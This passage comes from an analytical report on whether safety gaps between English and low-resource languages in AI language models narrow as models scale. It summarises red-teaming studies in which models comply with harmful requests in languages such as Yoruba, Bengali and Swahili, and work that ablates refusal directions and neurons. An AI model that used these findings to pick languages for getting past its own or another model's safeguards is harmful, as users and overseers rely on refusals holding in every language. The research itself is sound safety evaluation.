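|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 67.8% | 70.3% | 2.5 points | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 49.7% | 56.6% | 7.0 points | 1.14 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-VL | 23.8% | 35.7% | 11.9 points | 1.50 | 0.58 |

The gap widened on all three scales, so the result doesn't depend on which one is used. The test is large enough that the sampling error is about half a point. A second automated judge, from a different developer, gave gaps of 3.8, 7.9 and 12.7 points. Each generation refused no more than 1.5% of harmless requests in either group of languages, so the newer models did not become safer by refusing everything.

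The unsafe-response rate on text-based risks still fell by about half in the other eight languages, from 70% to 36%, but it fell by almost two-thirds in English and Chinese.

On picture-based requests, safety in the other languages also worsened relative to English and Chinese, but from a different starting point. Qwen2-VL was 7.7 points less safe in English and Chinese than in the other languages. Qwen2.5-VL was nearly equally safe in both groups, and Qwen3-VL was 3.5 points less safe in the other languages. Shi and colleagues suggest that models had often failed to understand the pictures in the other languages, which kept their answers harmless by accident, and better comprehension would remove that protection.

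It is uncertain how far this result applies elsewhere. It comes from one developer's models, all small enough to run on a personal computer. The "other" languages are Arabic, French, German, Japanese, Norwegian, Finnish, Russian and Spanish. None of these is very poorly served, and most researchers would call several of them high-resource. Results also vary between them. On text-based risks, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL had an unsafe-response rate of 61% in English, 59% in Russian and 77% in Finnish. The averages are therefore a poor guide to any one language, and they don't include languages such as Yoruba or Khmer.

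Shi and colleagues also repeated the text-based requests without pictures on three models from other developers. Unsafe-response rates fell from 44% to 19% in English and Chinese and from 48% to 28% in the other languages, so the gap grew from 4 points to 9. If Qwen behaves similarly, its gaps in ordinary text conversations may be wider than the table shows and may follow a different trend.

Model size can't explain why the safety gap widened between generations, because the models tested averaged between 4.5 and 5 billion parameters in each generation. Alibaba changed both the training data and the safety training between generations, and the results don't show how much each change contributed.

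### Larger models of the same generation

The effect of size is easier to see within a generation. In all three generations, the percentage reduction in unsafe answers from the smallest model tested to the largest was greater in English and Chinese than in the other languages. The difference was 3.7 percentage points for Qwen2-VL, 6.1 for Qwen2.5-VL and 13.5 for Qwen3-VL. Using the second judge's ratings, it was 1.1, 6.6 and 5.5. The ratio of the unsafe-answer rate in the other languages to the rate in English and Chinese therefore rose with size, although the gap in percentage points may have fallen.

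Shi and colleagues also ran a smaller test on three much stronger models. These are the results for text-based risks, next to those of the small models from the same generations:

| | English and Chinese | Eight other languages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 and 7 billion | 49.7% | 56.6% | 7.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion | 23.7% | 26.5% | 2.8 points |
| Qwen3-VL, 2 to 8 billion | 23.8% | 35.7% | 11.9 points |
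| Qwen3-VL, 32 billion | 14.3% | 34.7% | 20.3 points |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7% | 28.1% | 13.4 points |

The larger model had a narrower safety gap between languages in the Qwen2.5-VL generation but a wider one in Qwen3-VL. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL had half the unsafe-response rate of the smaller Qwen2.5-VL models in every language. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL was much safer than the smaller Qwen3-VL models in English and Chinese but hardly safer in the other languages.

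The percentages for the stronger models are consistent with about 150 text-based requests per language, which would give each difference a margin of error of roughly 5 points either way. The narrowing of the gap in Qwen2.5-VL is within that margin, but the widening in Qwen3-VL is outside it. The difference between the two large Qwen models is also outside the margin. The newer one was less safe in the eight other languages, but it also had fewer than half as many parameters.

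This is the most direct evidence so far on whether scaling closes safety gaps, and it is mixed. It does count against the idea that safety training reliably carries over to other languages in larger models. The larger Qwen3-VL model was safer in English and Chinese, but that improvement barely carried over to French, Arabic or Finnish.

### Why the gap can widen before it narrows

The Qwen results seem to contradict MultiJail, where GPT-4 had a smaller gap than ChatGPT. Different starting points may explain much of the disagreement. A model without safety training helps with nearly every request in every language, so it has almost no gap. Qwen2-VL was close to that state, with rates near 70% in both groups. If developers then do most of their safety training in one or two languages, those languages improve first and a gap opens. Once the English rate is close to zero, it can't fall much further,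 so any later progress has to come from the other languages.

On ordinary requests, ChatGPT and GPT-4 had already reached that last stage, with English rates of 1% or less. Deng and colleagues also tested the same two models under a deliberate attack, where English was far from safe:

| | English | Average of nine other languages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary requests** | | | |
| ChatGPT | 0.6% | 10.2% | 9.6 points |
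| GPT-4 | 1.0% | 6.0% | 5.0 points |
| **Deliberate attack** | | | |
| ChatGPT | 72.1% | 80.9% | 8.9 points |
| GPT-4 | 28.3% | 40.7% | 12.5 points |

Between the same two models, the safety gap between English and other languages narrowed on ordinary requests but widened under attack. In log-odds, the gap under attack rose only from 0.50 to 0.56. Part of its growth in percentage points is therefore a ceiling effect, because ChatGPT under attack was already so unsafe in English that it could not be much worse in other languages.

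This account fits the few cases where researchers compared successive models, but not all the evidence. On XSafety, ChatGPT was much safer than PaLM-2 in English, with an unsafe response rate of 1% compared with 10%, yet it had the wider gap. A low rate in English makes a smaller gap possible, but developers still have to make the model safer in Bengali. Qwen3-VL and Gemini 3 both had rates of about 14% in English and Chinese, but their gaps were 20 and 13 points, respectively.

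If the account is broadly right, a narrowing gap on easy requests is weak evidence that the underlying difference has disappeared. M-GATE's first, easier set of sentences masked differences between translation systems in the same way. A model could refuse plainly worded requests equally well in 20 languages and still show a gap of 10 points on a more demanding test.

### No half-life for safety

For translation, M-GATE supplied scores for 53 models released over two years, all on the same sentences. None of the safety comparisons above has similar data. MultiJail covers two models, and Deng and colleagues tested the June 2023 versions of both, so their results can't be used to calculate a rate of change. *Lingua-SafetyBench* covers three generations of one model family, but the gap grew, so the half-life formula gives a negative number.

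Combining results from separate tests would not show a trend either, because results for the same model can differ more between tests than they change from one generation of models to the next. Lemofouet and colleagues cite another 2023 study in which 79% of requests to GPT-4 produced an unsafe answer in at least one low-resource language. Counted the same way, the MultiJail figure for GPT-4 is 23% across its three low-resource languages.

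The 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues comes closest to a common measure, because it tested 61 model configurations on the same set of requests. The set has as many requests and languages as MultiJail and may well be the same one. The study's results aren't directly comparable with the 2023 results, because a different model graded the answers on a different scale. But the same model graded all 61 configurations, so sorting them by developer and release date could give a first estimate of the trend.

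Without such an estimate, forecasters have to take the safety gap's rate of change from other data, and they have no safety trend to check that rate against. The direct evidence can still rule out some confident claims. A forecaster who applied the four-year half-life of the translation gap to Qwen's models would have predicted that the gap would shrink slightly with each generation, but it more than quadrupled over three generations. Any forecast range for the next few years should therefore include the possibility that some developers' gaps will grow, even while their models become safer in every language.

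That range also has to cover languages in which nobody has compared successive models. The poorest-served languages in these comparisons are Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, which are all widely spoken (Bengali has about 285 million native speakers). Lemofouet and colleagues found that African languages have fewer safety tests than the languages of other multilingual regions. The steepest gains in translation came in languages such as Tigrinya and Dzongkha, but none of the tests described here measured whether models also became safer in those languages over the same period.

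## Does a model that understands a language better behave more safely in it?

The history of translation quality can help forecast safety only if models become safer in a language as they get better at it. There are good reasons to expect this, and also to expect the opposite. A model that understands Hausa better is more likely to notice that a question in Hausa is about poisoning someone, and so to refuse it as it would in English. But it is also more able to write a correct, usable answer, whereas a model that can barely read Hausa would give a poisoner little help even without safety training.

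Both effects fit into one formula. Let *c* be the share of harmful requests in a language that a model understands, and *h* the share of those that it helps with. If a misunderstood request never leads to a harmful answer, the unsafe-response rate is

*u* = *c* × *h*

Suppose the English rate is 5% and a model's command of another language improves in three stages:

| | Understands (*c*) | Helps when it understands (*h*) | Unsafe-response rate | Safety gap |
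|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor command | 10% | 50% | 5% | none |
| Good command, English safety training has not carried over | 70% | 50% | 35% | 30 points |
| Good command, safety training has carried over | 95% | 5% | 5% | none |

A test that records only harmful answers can't distinguish the first stage from the last.

The unsafe-response rate rises whenever *c* grows by a larger factor than *h* shrinks. If comprehension goes from 40% to 60%, for example, *h* has to fall by a third to keep the rate the same. Once the model understands nearly everything, *c* can barely grow, so further changes in the rate depend almost entirely on *h*. The safety gap could therefore widen before it narrows, and it will narrow only if something lowers *h*.

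### Six models in Yoruba

Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, had people judge comprehension and harm separately. They put 400 openly harmful requests to six models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, a creole that shares much of its vocabulary with English. More than half of the requests were new and dealt with Nigerian matters such as election rumours and ethnic stereotypes. Two native speakers per language marked the answers, and the results come from a sample of 120 answers per model and language. These are the Yoruba results, in order of comprehension:

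| Model | Unsafe, English | Unsafe, Yoruba | Safety gap | Refused, Yoruba | Understood, Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 13% | 1% | −12 points | 1% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 11% | −23 points | 0% | 8% |
| Aya 101 | 60% | 25% | −35 points | 0% | 28% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16% | 31% | +15 points | 0% | 31% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 18% | 41% | +23 points | 1% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% | 6% | −7 points | 55% | 92% |

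Qwen3 understood 8% of the Yoruba requests and refused only 1%, so almost all of its answers were useless to anyone. Judged by unsafe answers alone, it would still rank as the safest of the six models in Yoruba, and as safer there than in English. Among the other models with poor comprehension, Llama 3.1 8B sometimes repeated the request word for word, and Aya 101 produced stock phrases unrelated to it.

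The unsafe-response rate mostly rises with comprehension until the last row, where it drops to 6%. Anyanwu and colleagues report a correlation of only 0.25 between comprehension and unsafe answers in Yoruba, but without Gemini it would be 0.90. In Pidgin, where every model understood at least half of the requests, the correlation was −0.76, so models that understood more tended to give fewer unsafe answers. These results fit a pattern in which harm rises with comprehension at first and falls later, though six models are very little evidence for it.

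The two Llama models provide the most direct evidence on scaling. The larger model gave unsafe responses less often than the smaller one in English (16% compared with 34%) but more often in Yoruba (31% compared with 11%). The safety gap, which is the Yoruba rate minus the English rate, went from −23 points to +15. In Pidgin, which the smaller model already read fairly well, the gap was 12 points for the smaller model and 15 for the larger. The two models are different releases, so size may not be the only cause, but the difference in Yoruba is well outside the sampling error of about 10 points.

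The comprehension figures are rough. Annotators rated GPT-4o Mini as understanding only half of the English requests, which is hard to believe. It refused 47% of them, and the annotators may have marked many of its short refusals as showing no understanding. They also judged 11% of Llama 3.1 8B's Yoruba answers harmful but rated it as understanding only 8% of the requests, so a confused answer can sometimes do harm, although the formula assumes it can't.

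GPT-4o Mini and Gemini both understood most of the Yoruba requests. GPT-4o Mini's refusal rate fell from 47% in English to 1% in Yoruba, while Gemini's fell only from 69% to 55%. Comprehension can't explain a difference that large. Anyanwu and colleagues could not determine which of Google's training choices made Gemini more consistent.

### Separating refusal from incomprehension

Some safety tests, such as TukaBench, have a separate category for confused answers. For *XL-SafetyBench*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 450 disguised harmful requests for each of ten countries, in one language per country. Some concern local crimes, such as fraud involving *jeonse*, a lump-sum housing deposit used in South Korea. An automated judge sorted the replies into unsafe answers, refusals, and irrelevant or incoherent answers.

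The study tested 10 leading international models and 27 models built for particular countries. The international models almost never gave irrelevant replies. Local models with lower unsafe-response rates tended to give more irrelevant replies (correlation −0.81). This is partly arithmetic, because unsafe replies, refusals and irrelevant replies add up to 100%, so a model that gives mostly unsafe replies has little room for irrelevant ones. But of the seven local models with unsafe-response rates below 35%, four gave more irrelevant replies than refusals. The French model CroissantLLM had an unsafe-response rate of only 8.0% and scored close to chance on a multilingual knowledge test.

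Choi and colleagues call this pattern "comprehension-masked safety". If a model is confused in the low-resource language, its safety gap looks too small, or too large if the test counts confused answers as failures, as the joint exercise led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute did.

A model can understand a language well and still behave unsafely in it. All ten international models understood the requests, yet their average unsafe-response rates ranged from 2.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 98.8% for Mistral Large 3. The difference must come mainly from what the developers did about safety. Rates also varied by country, from an average of 34.5% for the United States to 57.0% for the United Arab Emirates, and the models' scores on the knowledge test did not fully explain this. However, each country had its own requests, and some may have been harder to refuse. The test also covers only well-served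 and moderately served languages, including Hindi, Turkish and Indonesian, so the same models may still misunderstand a good deal in a less well served language such as Yoruba.

### Harm after reading a web page

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, compared small and large models on a two-step task. A user makes a harmful request and supplies the address of a web page that would help with it. The model decides whether to fetch the page and, if it does, then writes an answer. The researchers translated 296 such requests into six languages and left the pages in English.

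The first two columns of figures below show how often the answer was harmful when the model fetched the page. The last two multiply this rate by how often the model fetched the page, which gives roughly the share of all requests that led to a harmful answer. The low-resource languages are Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole.

| Models | Harmful after fetching, English | Harmful after fetching, low-resource | All requests, English | All requests, low-resource |
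|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four open, 3–14 billion parameters | 64.3% | 52.7% | 39% | 48% |
| Two open, 27–31 billion | 56.0% | 62.8% | 19% | 25% |
| Four closed | 46.5% | 60.7% | 18% | 43% |

Once they had the page, the small models did less harm in low-resource languages than in English, while the larger and closed models did more. Nawal and colleagues found that the small models did less harm mainly on requests they failed to understand. When the researchers required the small models to answer in Chinese or Hindi, only 40.0% of the harmless answers they audited were real refusals. In another 51.5%, the model said it had trouble with the language or gave an answer too muddled to use.

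The closed models also fit the rise-and-fall pattern across languages. After fetching, they gave harmful answers to 67.2% of requests in Chinese and Hindi, more than in English or the low-resource languages. They presumably understand Chinese better than Lao, but their safety training works best in English.

With both steps combined, however, even the small models did more harm in low-resource languages. They fetched the page for 92% of requests in those languages, compared with 62% in English. Fetching a page takes little understanding, since the request contains the address. Poor comprehension therefore gives less protection when a model can act before it understands the request.

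### The Stanford study

Zhang and colleagues at Stanford University ran the largest of these comparisons, with 1.9 million answers. They gave 315 requests from MultiJail to 16 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. They ran most of the models at four randomness settings, for a total of 61 configurations.

A raw unsafe-response rate mixes several causes. To separate them, Zhang and colleagues borrowed a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of pupils and the difficulty of questions at the same time. Here the pupils are model configurations, and a correct answer is a safe one:

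*P*(safe) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)), where *x* = *α* × [(*θ* + *δ*) − (*β* + *γ* + *τ*)]

- *θ* is the configuration's general safety.
- *δ* adjusts it for one language. A negative *δ* means that the configuration is less safe in that language than its English results and the other terms would suggest.
- *β* is how hard the request is to handle safely in English.
- *γ* is the extra difficulty of a language, common to all requests and configurations.
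- *τ* is the extra difficulty of one request in one language, beyond everything above.
- *α* is how sharply the request separates safer configurations from less safe ones.

For English, *δ*, *γ* and *τ* are all zero. If a configuration has a *θ* of 1 and a request has a *β* of −1 and an *α* of 1, *x* is 2 in English and the chance of a safe answer is 88%. If *δ* is −0.3, *γ* is 0.2 and *τ* is 0.5 in Swahili, *x* falls to 1 and the chance falls to 73%.

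The data alone can't separate *γ* from *τ*, because making every request a little harder looks the same as making the language harder. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose the 40 requests that behaved most alike across languages and held their *τ* close to zero. For the others, they assumed *τ* was near zero unless the answers clearly showed otherwise.

Language mattered less than the model or the request. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, predictions of whether an answer was safe scored 0.53 when based only on the language and 0.70 when based only on the configuration. The full predictive model scored 0.94. However, more requests in low-resource languages got a safe answer on one attempt and an unsafe one on the next from the same configuration, which helps an attacker who can keep trying.

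#### What the 1% refers to

Zhang and colleagues also asked whether bad translations caused the gaps. They scored the translated requests with four automatic measures and had native speakers rate 945 of the Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations. The correlation between translation quality and *τ* was about −0.10, so quality explained roughly 1% of the variance in these request-specific gaps.

The 1% concerns the quality of the test questions, so it does not show that language ability has almost nothing to do with safety. Every configuration received the same Swahili sentences, however well it handled Swahili. A model's command of the language would show up mostly in *δ*, or in *γ* if all models shared the same weakness, and Zhang and colleagues did not compare either with a measure of language ability. The study therefore leaves open whether understanding a language better makes a model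 safer in that language.

A few mistranslations did matter a lot. In Bengali, a question about hot-wiring a car became one about warming up a car. Only 43% of the answers to it counted as safe, and its *τ* was 8.2, among the highest in the study. The Chinese translation turned a question about drugging someone's drink into one about secretly drinking it. Native speakers found noticeable problems in 11% of the translations they rated. A handful of such errors could produce a small safety gap on this test.

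#### The configurations that were least safe in English

The 22 configurations that did worst in English were all 16 of xAI's Grok configurations, all four of DeepSeek's and two of Anthropic's five. Different settings of the same model behave much alike, so it is fairer to count models, of which 6 of 16 did worst in English. The difference was large for Grok, which gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. The GPT models and most of the Claude models followed the usual pattern of being safer in English.

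Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok's lower unsafe-response rate in Javanese than in English could be explained by Grok not understanding the requests. They used another model to flag answers in which Grok said it could not read the language, asked for a translation, or wrote something unrelated to the request. This model flagged 4% of Javanese answers and smaller shares of the Swahili and Bengali ones. Excluding the flagged answers raised the Javanese unsafe-response rate only from 15.4% to 16.1%, still about 6 points below English.

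The check catches confusion only when the answer shows it, so a model that half understands a request and refuses because of an alarming word would count as having understood. Zhang and colleagues read 300 pairs of answers and found detailed compliance in English but brief refusals in low-resource languages. They have no explanation for the reversal, though they suggest that developers may have balanced helpfulness and safety differently.

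For these models, the safety gap was already negative in languages they could read. Better comprehension might therefore not improve safety, or might even close the gap by making answers in Bengali as harmful as those in English.

### Changing comprehension within one model

These comparisons are between models or languages that differ in more than comprehension. In *Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning*, Habib, Habib and colleagues (2026) varied comprehension within the same models. They asked five models to explain 53 Bengali slurs, first directly and then with step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning raised the share of correct explanations from 89% to 95%, and the share of answers that repeated the slur from 93% to 96%. Better understanding did not make the models more careful, but the test is a weak measure of harm because it is hard to explain a word without using it. When they answered directly,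 the models repeated English slurs 93% of the time, the same rate as for Bengali.

Further training also changes comprehension. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined small models after extra training on harmless text in various languages. In one Gemma model, general ability and compliance with harmful requests both rose. In a small Llama model, compliance rose while ability fell, and in several other models compliance mostly fell while ability rose or stayed the same. If comprehension had a fixed effect on safety, ability and compliance should have had the same relationship in every model.

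### Is harm poorly represented, or recognised and ignored?

Whether scaling helps depends on why a model that refuses a request in English answers it in Khmer. The model may not detect that the request is harmful in Khmer, or it may detect the harm and still not refuse. Researchers have examined models' internal activity to find out which happens.

Each layer of a model turns a prompt into a long list of numbers, *a*. Researchers average these lists over many harmful prompts and over many harmless ones, and subtract the second average from the first. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction *v* that points from harmless to harmful. A prompt's harmfulness score is how far it lies along that direction:

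*s* = *a* · *v*

*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability* (ICML 2026) attributes unsafe responses in low-resource languages to how models represent prompts internally. It found that the representations of harmful and harmless prompts are much closer together in these languages than in English, and that this smaller distance correlates strongly with unsafe-response rates. Training two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to restore the distance cut their unsafe-response rates in low-resource languages to near zero. *The Hidden Space of Safety* (2025) had already reported large differences between languages in how safety training separates toxic from harmless text.

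*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* disputes this. It took the direction *v* from ten high-resource languages and applied it to 13 others, in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful prompt scored higher on *v* than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time, often in languages where the model rarely refused. The direction also contributes to refusal, since removing it from the computation cut refusals of harmful prompts in high-resource languages to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in the other two models.

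Scores were lower in low-resource languages, but they still distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones. Suppose harmful prompts in English score about 8, harmless ones score about 2, and the model refuses anything above 5. If the Khmer scores are 4 and 1, a cut-off of 2.5 would still separate the two groups well, but the model's cut-off of 5 lets nearly all the harmful prompts through.

If this account is right, moving the cut-off should fix much of the problem. The researchers set a new cut-off using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples per language, then pushed prompts that fell above it along the harmful direction. Refusals of harmful requests in six low-resource languages rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, closing about half the gap with high-resource languages, where the rate was 87.9%. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 9.8% to 12.7%.

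In Gemma, 94% of the remaining failures were harmful prompts that still fell below the new cut-off. In Qwen, 68% were prompts that the model answered even though the method had correctly flagged them and pushed the model towards refusal. Poor recognition therefore explains much of the remaining failure in Gemma but less of it in Qwen.

The two accounts are closer than their titles suggest. In the Khmer example, the distance between harmful and harmless prompts has shrunk from 6 to 3, which fits the separability account, but the two groups are still easy to tell apart, which fits the action-failure account. The accounts disagree mainly about whether the remaining distance is enough. The success of the small repair favours the action-failure account for many prompts, though a score that separates two sets of prompts may partly reflect their typical words and topics rather than the model's understanding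 of what the user wants.

A third study points to the same failure to act, on weaker evidence. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, built a dataset called LoDNA with harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Each prompt has a literal translation and a version rewritten for local culture. They calculated how much of the English harmful direction reappeared in each language:

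retained share = (*r*ₑₙ · *r*) / (*r*ₑₙ · *r*ₑₙ) × 100%

where *r*ₑₙ is the difference between the average harmful and harmless prompt in English and *r* is the same difference in the other language. The share was below 10% for all but one of the published pairs of language and model, and often negative. The exception was Swahili in Llama, with 27%.

Oppong and colleagues conclude that the models encode the harmful concepts but don't pass them on to whatever produces refusals. They base this on the literal and local versions, which pointed in nearly the same direction within each language. But two versions of one request could resemble each other because they share a topic and a language, whether or not the model represents harm. Taken alone, a retained share near zero suggests that the English direction is a poor measure of harm in these languages, which fits the separability account at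 least as well.

Oppong and colleagues' best evidence that a model can understand a harmful request and still fail to refuse it is an example in which Mistral complied in fluent Swahili. In other cases, the models copied prompts, switched languages or produced corrupted Amharic script, which are failures of comprehension. The researchers also note that the software splits Amharic into so many fragments that the splitting alone may distort their measurements.

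Their results are hard to reconcile with the action-failure paper, which found a usable harmful direction in Amharic and Swahili too. That paper averaged its direction over ten languages, while Oppong and colleagues used English alone, with different prompts. A direction common to ten languages is probably less tied to features specific to English, and so more likely to work in other languages.

### What each account implies for scaling

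If models represent harm poorly in low-resource languages, scaling should help. More text and more cross-lingual transfer would help a model understand requests, and its representations of harmful and harmless prompts would move further apart as translation improved. Safety would then improve along with translation, perhaps with a delay.

If models recognise harm but fail to act on it, better comprehension won't fix the problem, because *c* will rise towards 100% while *h* stays high. GPT-4o Mini looks like an example in Yoruba, since it understood most requests and refused almost none. The fix might take little work, but developers would have to make it in each language, and how soon they did so would depend more on their priorities than on the amount of training text.

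The low scores are also consistent with a mixture of the two. If they are low because a model responds more weakly to everything in a language it knows poorly, scaling could raise them past the existing cut-off without any safety work. To test this, researchers would have to measure the scores in successively larger models of one family. The three mechanism studies used models with at most 9 billion parameters, so they can't show whether the fault shrinks with size. In the Yoruba study, the larger Llama model understood about four times as many requests as the smaller one and still refused none, which is a hint that the fault may not shrink quickly.

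A forecast based on translation is most likely to be wrong for languages such as Tigrinya and Dzongkha. OpenAI's models could barely translate them in 2024 but translated them fairly well in 2026, and *c* grows fastest during this stage of improvement. Unless the models learned to refuse harmful requests in these languages as they learned to understand them, the safety gaps have probably widened over the two years in which the translation gaps shrank the most.

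## Can safety training and filters carry over from English?

Understanding Hausa better won't close a model's safety gap unless the model also refuses more of the harmful requests it understands. Developers rarely do safety training in Hausa, so those refusals would have to come from safety training in English, or a filter outside the model could block what the model fails to refuse.

### How English training could change behaviour in Hausa

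Suppose a developer trains a model to decline when someone asks in English for help poisoning a person. For this to work in Hausa as well, four things have to go right:

1. General training has taught the model to represent the Hausa request much as it represents the English one, so that both activate the same internal features.
2. Safety training has tied refusal to those shared features and not to English words such as "poison".
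3. The Hausa request activates the features strongly enough to set off a refusal.
4. The model can write a refusal that a Hausa speaker understands.

Scaling should help models share representations across languages and write Hausa, since both are part of general language ability. It is less clear that scaling helps tie refusal to the shared features. If all the training examples are in English, the rule "refuse English sentences about poisoning" fits them as well as a rule that covers every language. The dispute over how models represent harmful requests is about how often the signal is too weak.

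A developer can also try to skip this chain by doing the safety training in Hausa itself.

### An early attempt in ten languages

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, tried this on the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. They took an English dataset of preferred and rejected answers and translated it by machine into four other high-resource languages and five low-resource ones: Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Urdu and Khalkha Mongolian. They first fine-tuned the model to imitate the good answers in all ten languages, then applied reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on the translated preferences. They also tested Meta's own chat version of Llama 2. These are the shares of relevant answers that were harmful:

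| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | High-resource | Low-resource | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 77.4% | 80.4% | 3.0 points |
| Fine-tuned in ten languages | 57.4% | 70.6% | 13.2 points |
| Reinforcement learning added | 66.0% | 78.0% | 12.0 points |
| Meta's chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% | 21.4 points |

Safety training created most of the difference between high-resource and low-resource languages, even when every language had the same examples. Adding reinforcement learning made the fine-tuned model worse in both groups. Shen and colleagues also fine-tuned on one language at a time. Training in a high-resource language helped only high-resource languages, and training in a low-resource language helped neither group.

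The percentages leave out irrelevant answers, so they correspond to *h*, the share of understood requests that a model helps with, not the unsafe-response rate. Meta's chat version gave relevant answers to 90.8% of requests in high-resource languages but only 36.8% in low-resource ones. Multiplying the averages suggests that about 32% of all requests in high-resource languages led to a harmful answer, compared with about 21% in low-resource ones. By that count, the model was safer in the low-resource languages because it often failed to follow the request. If a later model understood every request and *h* stayed at 57%, its unsafe-response rate in those languages would rise from 21% to 57%.

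Shen and colleagues argue that the problem comes from general training, since balanced safety data rules out the safety stage as the cause. To test this, *The Language Barrier* repeated the fine-tuning on ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with extra general training on multilingual text. ALMA had a harmful share of 55.0% in high-resource languages and 68.2% in low-resource ones. Both shares were 2.4 points lower than Llama 2's, so the extra multilingual text made the model slightly safer in both groups but left the gap between them at 13.2 points.

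Bad training data is another possible explanation. A translation model with 1.3 billion parameters produced all the safety examples in Kamba and Igbo, and it also translated the test requests and the answers. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that this added noise, and they could not afford a high-quality human evaluation.

### Reward models that guess

The reward model may explain why reinforcement learning failed. It has to pick the better of two answers, so guessing would be right half the time. In *The Language Barrier*, it was right 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages and 49.4% in low-resource ones. Training on its choices therefore pushes the model towards the better answer more often than the worse one in high-resource languages. In low-resource languages, it pushes the model in each direction about equally often, so longer training only adds noise.

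Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026) build a general argument on this result in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, a position paper from the machine-learning conference ICML. They review 207 studies of language-model safety, only 18 of which meaningfully evaluated low-resource languages. They argue that safety training added after general training can't work well where reward models do no better than chance. They also argue that scaling won't solve the problem, on the grounds that reward models stay at chance in low-resource languages whatever their size.

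The evidence for that last claim is thin. The accuracy figures match those of Shen and colleagues, who tested two versions of one 7-billion-parameter reward model, and Lucas and colleagues themselves say the figures need independent replication. They also cite M-RewardBench, the main multilingual test of reward models, but none of its 23 languages counts as low-resource, according to *Do LVLM Judges Generalize Across Languages?* (2026).

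Reward models are improving on that test. *CroCo* (2026) reports that two newer evaluators, a reward model and a general model used as a judge, beat the test's original baselines. But *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026), a study of four reward models and four AI judges, finds that evaluators tend to score equivalent answers higher in languages with fewer resources. A uniform bonus would not affect a choice between two Hausa answers, but it would let bad Hausa answers pass a fixed threshold. A forecast most needs the accuracy test repeated on a large, recent reward model in languages like Kamba, but nobody appears to have done this.

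Lucas and colleagues also ran their own experiment on English dialects, which share most of their training text with standard English. Twenty safety classifiers averaged 82.8% accuracy on standard American English and 67.1% across 50 dialects. Fine-tuning on dialect data cut the overall difference to 0.2 points or less, though the classifiers still missed harmful content about 6 points more often in six of the dialects. Lucas and colleagues take the remaining difference as proof that later training can't make up for a shortage of early text. I think the more important finding is that targeted training removed nearly all of a 16-point gap.

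### Toxic language, where English training did carry over

A reward model that guesses in Kamba is no obstacle if training in English is enough. For one safety problem it largely was. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, trained six models on 24,576 pairs of toxic and harmless English text. They used direct preference optimisation, which learns from the pairs without a separate reward model. They then gave each model toxic openings in 17 languages, sampled 25 continuations of each, and counted how often at least one continuation was toxic:

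| Model | Before | After training in English |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT, 1.3 billion | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM, 1.7 billion | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM, 7.1 billion | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya-23, 8 billion | 56.8% | 23.2% |

The larger models improved less than the two small ones, probably because the researchers adjusted under 2% of the larger models' parameters but all of the small models' parameters. The training made every model's text somewhat less fluent.

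Li and colleagues also looked for the mechanism and found internal units that respond to toxic openings and promote toxic words in many languages. English training made these units less active, so toxicity fell in every language tested. The effect was smallest in Hindi, Korean and Czech, which mGPT probably represents less like English. Across languages, the reduction correlated strongly with how well the model could match English sentences to their translations. This is encouraging for scaling, because better general training should improve that matching.

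The toxicity result doesn't settle whether refusals carry over from English. A commercial toxicity scorer supports all 17 languages, so none is as poorly served as Kamba. Avoiding toxic words is also easier to transfer than refusing, because the model only has to suppress something in its own output. To refuse, it has to recognise what the user wants and then respond differently.

### Finding the parts that languages share

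Two studies from 2026 looked for similar shared mechanisms behind refusals. In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) searched separately in each language for neurons (the individual units of a network) that mattered when a model refused a harmful request but not when it answered an ordinary one. They then kept the neurons that each language shared with English.

Switching off the overlapping neurons raised the unsafe-response rate of Qwen3 8B on MultiJail from 22.1% to 34.0% in languages other than English. Switching off the same number of random neurons raised it only to 23.1%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the rate rose from 35.1% to 40.7%, compared with 36.5% for random neurons. Languages with a larger overlap also tended to be safer. So refusals in Bengali or Nepali depend partly on the neurons that produce refusals in English.

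Switching off all of a language's safety neurons did far more damage than switching off only the shared ones, raising Llama's average rate across all the tested languages from 31.5% to 67.5%. Zhang, Xie and colleagues' results therefore don't support their further conclusion that these languages have no safety mechanisms of their own.

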